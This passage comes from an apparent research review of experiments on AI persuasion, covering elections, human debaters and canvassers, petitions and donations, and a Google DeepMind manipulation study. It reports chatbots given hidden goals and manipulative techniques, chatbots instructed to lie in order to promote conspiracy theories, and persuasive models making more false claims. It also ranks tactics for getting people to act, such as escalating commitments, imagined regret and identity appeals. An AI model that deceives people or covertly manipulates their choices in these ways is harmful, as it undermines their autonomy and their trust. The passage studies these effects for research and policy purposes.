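This correlation doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write longer replies. The estimate of 0.77 is also based on only eight prompts, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect. Participants did report learning more from the more persuasive chatbots, which is some evidence that the claims mattered.

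If persuasion depends on facts, AI may have an advantage over people. A canvasser may remember three statistics about housing, while a chatbot can produce 25 in a few minutes, too fast for the voter to look any of them up.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had another AI model, with access to web search, score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' lenient threshold for counting a claim as accurate. The fact-checkers checked only messages from the older version of GPT-4o, so how well the scoring worked for other models is less certain.

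Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 points in one experiment and 14 in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Selecting the most persuasive replies from open models lowered their accuracy by about 2 points. Imitation training made the open models about 5 points more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

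The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. But participants in those conversations also heard more accurate claims, about 16 instead of five. Whether they ended up better or worse informed depends on which claims they remembered and how much each one mattered.

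The falsehoods may be a by-product of the method. A model that has to produce 25 facts about bus subsidies may run out of accurate ones and start to guess. The researchers tested whether falsehoods themselves increase persuasion by telling one model to make up information. Persuasion did not rise, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A separate analysis also found that, among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive.

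A newer chatbot seems to have largely avoided the trade-off. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which it made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the British experiments, and 95.7 percent of those claims passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, but the result suggests that the problem in 2025 was partly due to the models' limited knowledge. If so, better models could be both more persuasive and more accurate.

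That would do little to stop someone who wants people to believe something false. There are true facts on both sides of an argument about bus subsidies, but few that support the claim that the moon landing was faked. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbot argued either for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers did not find that arguing for the truth was consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the chatbot as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

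A simple instruction to use only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But someone who runs an open model and writes its instructions can avoid both safeguards.

Chatbots can also leave people better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports several randomised trials, with 2,858 people in total, in which talking to an AI about political issues increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did. The result held across different models and prompts.

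### Elections in three countries

People usually hold their choice between two presidential candidates much more firmly than their opinions on individual policies, particularly late in a campaign. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could shift that choice. They ran experiments around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for one of the two leading candidates in a conversation of three to five rounds.

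In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved voters who had favoured the other candidate by around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to the figure in the British experiments.

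The gap between the countries has several possible explanations. By the autumn of 2024 Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years, and few can have lacked an opinion of him. Poles and Canadians may have known less about their candidates and been more open to new information. American politics is also unusually polarised. Three elections are too few to separate these explanations, but the results suggest that persuasion is weakest in the contests that receive the most attention. Lin and colleagues also found large effects when they tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had probably thought about much less.

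Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai blame this on imbalances in what the models "know".

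If this is right, an operator could unintentionally spread more falsehoods for one party than for another. A company that gave every campaign the same chatbot on the same terms would still not treat them equally, because voters would hear more accurate information from one side. The imbalance could also hurt the less accurate side if journalists checked its chatbot's claims.

### Personalisation

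Campaigns have long hoped to persuade people by tailoring messages to each person, and AI makes this much cheaper. This tailoring worries many people more than any other feature of AI persuasion, partly because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was widely reported to have used Facebook data to tailor messages in 2016.

The largest test found a real but small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, and gave others up to nine further details as well, such as age, education and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

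Other experiments found larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI-written messages that matched the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81 percent higher than with a human debater. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 64 percent. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

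The debate result is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks. It compares each version of GPT-4 with people. One version had a clear advantage and the other an unclear one, which doesn't establish that the two versions differ. An experiment with hundreds of participants also gives much less precise estimates than one with tens of thousands. The British figure therefore deserves more weight, at least for chatbots that argue about policy and know only a few facts about the listener.

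Tailoring can help only if people differ in which argument moves them most. If one argument for a new railway moves everyone by 10 points and another moves everyone by 8, the campaign should use the first for everybody. But suppose an argument about jobs moves young people by 12 points and older people by 4, while an argument about pollution does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, using either argument for everybody shifts opinion by an average of 8 points, while using the more effective argument for each group shifts it by 12.

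The effect of targeting seems to vary across real issues. Velez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which both targeted and untargeted messages changed opinions on universal basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy.

Some tailoring also happens in any conversation. If you tell a chatbot that you oppose the railway because of the noise, it will talk about noise, whether or not it knows your age and party. This may partly explain why conversations persuade people more than written messages do. In the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, every chatbot in the treatment group had the participant's own reasons from the start. There was no untailored version for comparison, so the main results can't show how much the tailoring contributed. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation and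 found that the effect persisted in most of them.

None of these studies tested a chatbot that someone has confided in every day for a year, which is probably the kind of personalisation people fear most. Such a chatbot would have far more than nine facts about the person, who might also trust it.

### What the experiments leave out

Participants in the British experiments could leave after two messages and keep their basic fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns, so money doesn't seem to have been their only reason for staying. But they had already set aside time for a paid survey, and nobody knows how many voters would start such a conversation at home. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on real-world effects. A chatbot that covertly tried to persuade people in everyday conversations for eight weeks had only about a tenth of the effect of a single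 open attempt.

The choice of participants may matter too. In a test on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, Velez and colleagues found that single conversations about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. Among registered voters recruited by email, a similar conversation moved opinion by 0.36. The two tests differed in other ways, but people who take surveys regularly may be easier to persuade, or more willing to report a change. But when Costello and colleagues repeated their conspiracy experiment with a group of survey-takers known for being inattentive, belief still fell by about 11 points.

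Nearly all the outcomes are answers to survey questions, which participants can change without consequence. Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought was wanted. Politeness probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since part of it remained a month or more later. But a lasting change in someone's survey answers doesn't necessarily change how they vote, and the chatbots that change opinions most are not always the best at getting people to act.

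Finally, each participant heard only one side, while voters in a real campaign usually hear from the other side too. The 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that hearing the other side matters, because a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But the researchers knew exactly what each person had heard and could reach them again, whereas a rival campaign usually wouldn't know which voters a chatbot had talked to or what it had told them in private.

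## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders and campaign advertisements

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 9 points adds little to a campaign's power if a canvasser or television advertisement would have shifted them as much, although it may be cheaper. Researchers have therefore compared AI directly with people and with advertisements. Until early 2025, most of these comparisons found little difference. In the largest recent experiments, AI was clearly more persuasive, at least in typed conversations with paid volunteers.

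### Early comparisons

In 2024, Anthropic compared arguments by its Claude models with arguments by human writers. Each generation of models was more persuasive than the last, but the difference between its best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, and the human writers was small enough to be due to chance.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political videos. They first tested a chatbot that argued for cheaper university fees for undocumented immigrants against a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college. The two were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and about equally well when the researchers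 counted supporters instead.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer lead for AI. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with bonuses for the most accurate. Four in five chatted about each question with a partner, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner had instructions to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and the most successful human persuaders also earned a bonus. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 7.6 percentage points more often with Claude than with a human partner.

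The lead was not very robust. In a follow-up, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at steering people towards wrong answers. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were also ordinary survey participants, and the bonus was only £10.

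### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders a better chance in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

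The human persuaders came from four groups. The ordinary participants were a cross-section of British survey-takers. The tournament winners had placed highest among 1,154 people in a three-week persuasion contest. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

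| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary participants | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved listeners by about 13 points. The debaters had advantages besides their training. They chose the ten issues themselves, earned a bonus for each successful conversation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Even so, AI's lead over them was larger than their 3.6-point lead over ordinary participants.

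Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the group averages hid individuals as persuasive as AI. The most persuasive person, a debater, moved listeners by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI in the same experiments. These individual estimates are rough, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the statistical method pulls extreme results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual results were significantly better than AI's, whereas chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

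AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

### Speed and volume

The most obvious difference between AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

To find out whether people could learn to match AI, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them came for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. The coaching tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 points,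 which could be chance. Measured against AI's results in the same experiment, their deficit was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 points in the table compare them with AI's average over three experiments.)

The researchers also limited the AI to messages of about the same length as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before replying. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

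These results suggest that AI won mainly by delivering more material, not by understanding its listeners better. If it had been much better at choosing arguments or reading people, some of its lead should have survived in short messages. The coaching probably achieved so little because the debaters could learn what the AI would say but couldn't type it five times as fast. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much listeners had learned both fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

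AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of people and versions of AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for this number, AI and people did not differ significantly. Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that Claude was persuasive partly because it used words of complete certainty, such as "totally". But in the later experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

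It is not entirely clear how volume persuades. The experiment changed the length and the delay together, so it can't separate their effects. The AI also kept its instructions to rely on information, which may suit long messages better than short ones. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims are associated with more persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, so that even weak arguments would help.

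If AI's advantage comes mainly from volume, it should be smaller wherever volume is limited. A chatbot meant to pass as a person, for example, can't send 300 words in under a second. Participants rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like, but it was also 4.2 points less persuasive. On the telephone, both sides speak at roughly the same speed, so an AI caller might still remember more facts than a person but couldn't deliver five times as many words. This is only a prediction, since the experiments didn't test speech, but it matters for help-desk workers, who take many requests by phone.

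Even when slowed down, the AI tied in persuasiveness with some of the best debaters in the world, who had spent weeks preparing. An operator could also run thousands of copies of it at once.

### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised about £824,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which the researchers instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

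Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. Even if all these extra donors had given the full pound, they would account for only 6 pence of the 14.7 pence difference, so most of it came from larger donations.

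The money was real, but people may give up a pound they have just received more easily than £10 a month from their own bank account. The canvassers also could not be seen or heard. Their firm's record for Save the Children shows that they knew the cause well, but they may have had less practice at raising money by typing.

### Effects after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners back. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable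 effect on how much participants gave.

About 14 percent of AI's original effect on opinions therefore remained. In the British experiments of 2025, around 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1 percent would have remained after five months (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part persists. The lasting effect is further evidence that people were not just being polite.

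An effect that falls from 13 points to 2 is most useful to a campaign just before a vote. A campaign might renew the effect by talking to the same voters repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need testing.

### Text, strangers and paid time

The human persuaders in these experiments had one text conversation with a stranger, whereas a canvasser in a real campaign might meet a voter in person several times in the first four months. Other research has found that messages from friends can be unusually effective, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to a friend, a doctor or a trusted colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

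It is less clear how much people lose by typing instead of speaking. Rapport may be easier to build face to face, but the researchers cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. The chat program also limited people by preventing them from pasting in text and from typing while they waited for a reply. Staff who answer voters' messages for a real campaign could paste in prepared paragraphs, which might close part of the gap.

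As in the earlier experiments, the listeners were paid survey participants, so the results provide little evidence about people who would refuse such a conversation. Many listeners took part in several sessions, but AI also led in their first, so repeated participation doesn't explain its lead.

### AI against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with political videos using newer models. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The issues were university fees for undocumented immigrants and a rise in the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The main outcome was the percentage of people who took the persuader's side, so the results aren't directly comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.

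On university fees, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, chatbots that argued against the rise moved 13.6 percent of people to their side. A technical fault left the planned video blank, so the researchers used the result for a similar video from their 2025 study. That video had an effect of 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, but only the comparison on university fees was fully randomised.

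Chen and colleagues attribute AI's improvement since the 2025 study to more capable models, but there are other possible reasons. In the earlier study, the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation and followed detailed instructions, based on training for canvassers, to listen, build rapport and use simple language. In the first of the new experiments, they typically wrote 614 words, and half of them received no advice on how to persuade. If volume matters as much as the experiments with debaters suggest, longer messages alone could explain much of the difference. The conversations with chatbots also lasted several times as long as the videos.

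The models were not equally persuasive. In the second experiment, the average effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Claude had also come first in the earlier experiment. But these averages combine two prompts, and the order changes when the prompts are separated:

| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt to use information |
| --- | --- | --- |
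| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-5 had the largest effect of all. The prompt to use information had worked best in the 2025 British experiments, but here it gave no overall advantage. It made OpenAI's models less persuasive in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok were less than 1 point in the first experiment and about 3 points in the second, and could be due to chance. A developer who tests a new model with a single prompt could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive it is.

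The researchers also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive, but those with more calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, were much more persuasive. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees with it.

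These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more facts mean more persuasion. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, since a chatbot can make dozens of checkable claims without naming a source or quoting a figure. But it is safer to conclude that a large volume of relevant argument persuades people than that evidence in particular does.

### The effects of ordinary campaigning

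A chatbot may persuade more people than a campaign advertisement does and still persuade very few. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in only two rare situations. In one, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, a campaign contacted people long before the election and measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

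A one-minute video could move opinion by 13.5 points in a survey even though advertising has no average effect in elections, because the two effects were measured differently. The survey measured opinions on a policy immediately after people watched the video. The field experiments measured the choice between candidates, which most voters hold more firmly, amid everything else in a campaign. Experts estimated in 2025 that a video keeps about 14 percent of its survey effect as a YouTube advertisement, which would reduce the 13.5 points to about 2. The reduction could be even larger for a chatbot, because using one takes more effort than leaving a video running.

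Conversation can persuade people outside surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes by talking to people at length. AI's advantage is likely to matter more in a referendum on an unfamiliar question than in a presidential race, as the election experiments with chatbots also suggested.

### Whether persuasion by facts is reassuring

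Stafford thinks people who change their minds in response to facts are behaving reasonably. A commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* applies this view to the contest between AI and human experts. Stafford argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". He adds that people are naturally sceptical and can choose whether to listen. Few people give an opposing view 14 minutes of sincere attention in daily life.

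In 2025, Stafford considered a more pessimistic possibility, that rival campaigns might race to find facts that suit them, invent more when those run out, and eventually corrupt the institutions that produce reliable ones. He thinks some of this already happens without AI. But he expects the side with the truth to have an advantage in the long run, as long as people share common ground through conversation, the media and fact-checkers.

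The quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues offers some support for this. People who took it alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4 percent, so about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong became right (12.2 / 29.8). When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1 percent, so about 22 percent of the answers that would have been right became wrong (15.1 / 70.2). By this measure, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

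Quiz takers also became more suspicious, as Stafford would predict. Some stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, people followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent before. People who resist once may just be harder to persuade, but human persuaders saw no similar drop.

People can learn this way only if they know enough to catch the falsehood. In the political conversations, listeners mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Within a single conversation, persuasion seems to depend more on whether claims are plausible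 than on whether they are true.

Stafford's argument is about the long run, so experiments with conversations lasting a few minutes can't refute it. But private conversations may make errors harder to correct. If a newspaper prints a false figure about rents, one of its thousands of readers may know better. If a chatbot gives thousands of voters the same figure in private, they might never repeat it to anyone who could correct it.

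## Experiments on action and on manipulation

Two large studies from 2026 measured both what people said they believed and what they did after talking to a chatbot. The first used real petitions. The second used choices about policies, investments and health supplements, and examined how often the chatbot tried to manipulate people.

### Petitions and donations

For the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. The computer assigned each person one of eight real petitions, from organisations such as the Woodland Trust and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model that had been told to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

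The researchers counted only completed signatures, which also required agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. According to Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026), a news report on a review by the UK AI Security Institute, the share who signed rose from about 21 percent to about 40 percent.

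The effects on money and effort were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the average gift by 8 pence. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7 pence. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

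Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with other randomised experiments on petitions, some of which used face-to-face canvassing. The chatbots' effects were similar to those in the earlier work and often larger, though the earlier experiments differed widely in method. It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to the AI's skill. The control group didn't talk about the petition at all, so some of the extra signatures may have come from spending seven minutes thinking about the cause, and a leaflet might have produced some of them too.

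### Changing minds and winning signatures

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five AI models with three kinds of instructions. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

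These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so a person's opinions may still be related to what that person signs. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate correlation. With only 15 versions, the 95 percent interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79.

The results on information are more convincing because they were almost the same in both experiments. In the first, how much people said they had learned from a version correlated at 0.87 with its effect on their support for the petition, but at −0.15 with its effect on signing. In the second, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16. Facts about the issue, which did much to change opinions in the 2025 British experiments, gave no advantage in winning signatures.

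The second experiment compared the strategies directly. The examples in this table are invented, for a petition to protect trees.

| Strategy | Example | Rise in signing, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any mixture of the strategies below | The model chooses as it goes along | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan | "When we finish, I'll open the page and sign" | 21.2 |
| Building up commitments | Agree that trees matter, then that someone should act, then to sign | 20.6 |
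| Stirring emotion | Describe an ancient oak being felled | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Appealing to identity | "You sound like someone who acts on their values" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Imagining regret | "How would you feel if the wood were gone next year?" | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Showing what the action achieves | Name a wood that an earlier petition saved | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give figures on the loss of woodland | 16.2 |

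The facts-based strategy was the least effective at getting people to sign, although it had the largest effect on opinions. A developer that tested its models only on how far they shift opinions could therefore misjudge which is best at getting people to act. Other kinds of facts may be better at prompting action. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to explain what individual donations achieve, and it raised more money than professional canvassers.

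But even the weakest strategy worked well. The strategies' effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points, while their effects on opinion ranged from almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to persuade people to act may be getting them to start a conversation, not finding the right technique.

### Mobilising people who already agree

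Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. Hackenburg and colleagues think this distinction explains their results. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, but the researchers checked that the pattern wasn't simply due to supporters having little room to move up the opinion scale.

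An invented example shows how this could remove the correlation. Suppose half of the participants already support a petition. One chatbot gives facts that move the other half's support from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, which isn't enough to make them sign. It also raises signing among supporters by 20 percentage points. Another chatbot changes nobody's mind but helps supporters make a plan, which raises their signing by 35 percentage points. The first chatbot changes opinions much more, but the second raises signing across the whole group by 17.5 percentage points instead of 10.

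An opinion survey would miss the second chatbot's influence. Someone who has favoured electoral reform for 20 years may give the same survey answer before and after finally signing a petition. Political campaigns work hard to get their own supporters to vote, so moving supporters to act may be one of the more practical uses of persuasive AI.

Opinion surveys can also exaggerate how much AI persuasion changes what people do. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot that raised belief in a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the chatbot that argued against the theory had a large positive effect on those posts. People may hesitate to publicly support a theory they have only just begun to take seriously. If so, a chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories would do less damage through its users' posts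 than its effect on their beliefs suggests.

### From cheap actions to costly ones

Signing a petition takes very little effort. The participants were already at a screen, the study opened the petition for them, and signing took about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether the effects extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as vaccination.

A simple model shows why results for petitions can't be applied directly to more demanding actions. It assumes that people's willingness to act is normally distributed, and that they act if it exceeds a threshold that rises with how demanding the action is. If 21 percent of people would sign a petition without a conversation, the threshold is about 0.81 standard deviations above the average. To get 40 percent to sign, a conversation must raise everyone's willingness by about 0.55 standard deviations. If only 1 percent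 would give £50 a month without a conversation, the threshold for giving is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The same conversation would reduce that gap to 1.78, and about 3.8 percent of people would then give.

In the model, the same conversation raises the share of people who sign by 19 percentage points, but the share who give £50 a month by less than 3, because few people were close to giving. Even so, the number who give almost quadruples, which would matter to an attacker who needs only one success. The model probably overstates the effect on giving. It assumes that the conversation raises willingness equally in both cases, but people probably think harder about £50 a month than about a signature.

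Gatekeepers don't clearly belong at either end of this range. A help-desk worker can reset a password with less effort than it takes to sign a petition, but could lose their job for resetting the wrong one. Most gatekeepers also want to help the people who call, so they may resemble the supporters who needed only a prompt to act, though no petition experiment can establish this.

### Manipulation in three subjects and three countries

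Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some participants considered a public policy, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two fictional investment funds, one steady and one riskier. A third group chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one gentler.

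In each subject area, about a third of the participants talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest only read one-sided cards.

The study measures efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is whether people changed what they believed or did. Propensity is how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, whether or not they worked, so a model that manipulates clumsily can have high propensity and low efficacy.

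To measure efficacy, the researchers asked for people's views before and after they saw the cards or used the chatbot, then gave them a chance to act. People who had considered a policy could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (£3 in the UK) to a non-profit group. Those who had considered investments could stake an extra bonus on the plan they had just chosen, and those who had looked at supplements could give up some of their bonus for a trial. Participants learned only at the end that the groups and investments were fictitious. The percentages in this table are calculated from the study's combined counts for all three countries. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially held the opposite view to the one presented by the cards or the chatbot.

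| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

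The chatbots had their largest effects on investment decisions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helped people engage with the technical details better than cards could. In all three subject areas, the effects on what people did were smaller than those on what they said they preferred. Neither the difference in donations nor the difference in health trials was statistically significant.

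The petition results give a rough idea of how much conversation adds to reading. DeepMind's chatbots increased signing by 5 to 7 points over one-sided cards, while those in the British petition study increased it by 13 to 20 points over a neutral conversation. However, DeepMind always offered people a petition that matched their final view, so anyone who changed sides got a different petition. The British study showed people the same petition whatever they thought of it, which makes its results more useful for separating action from opinion.

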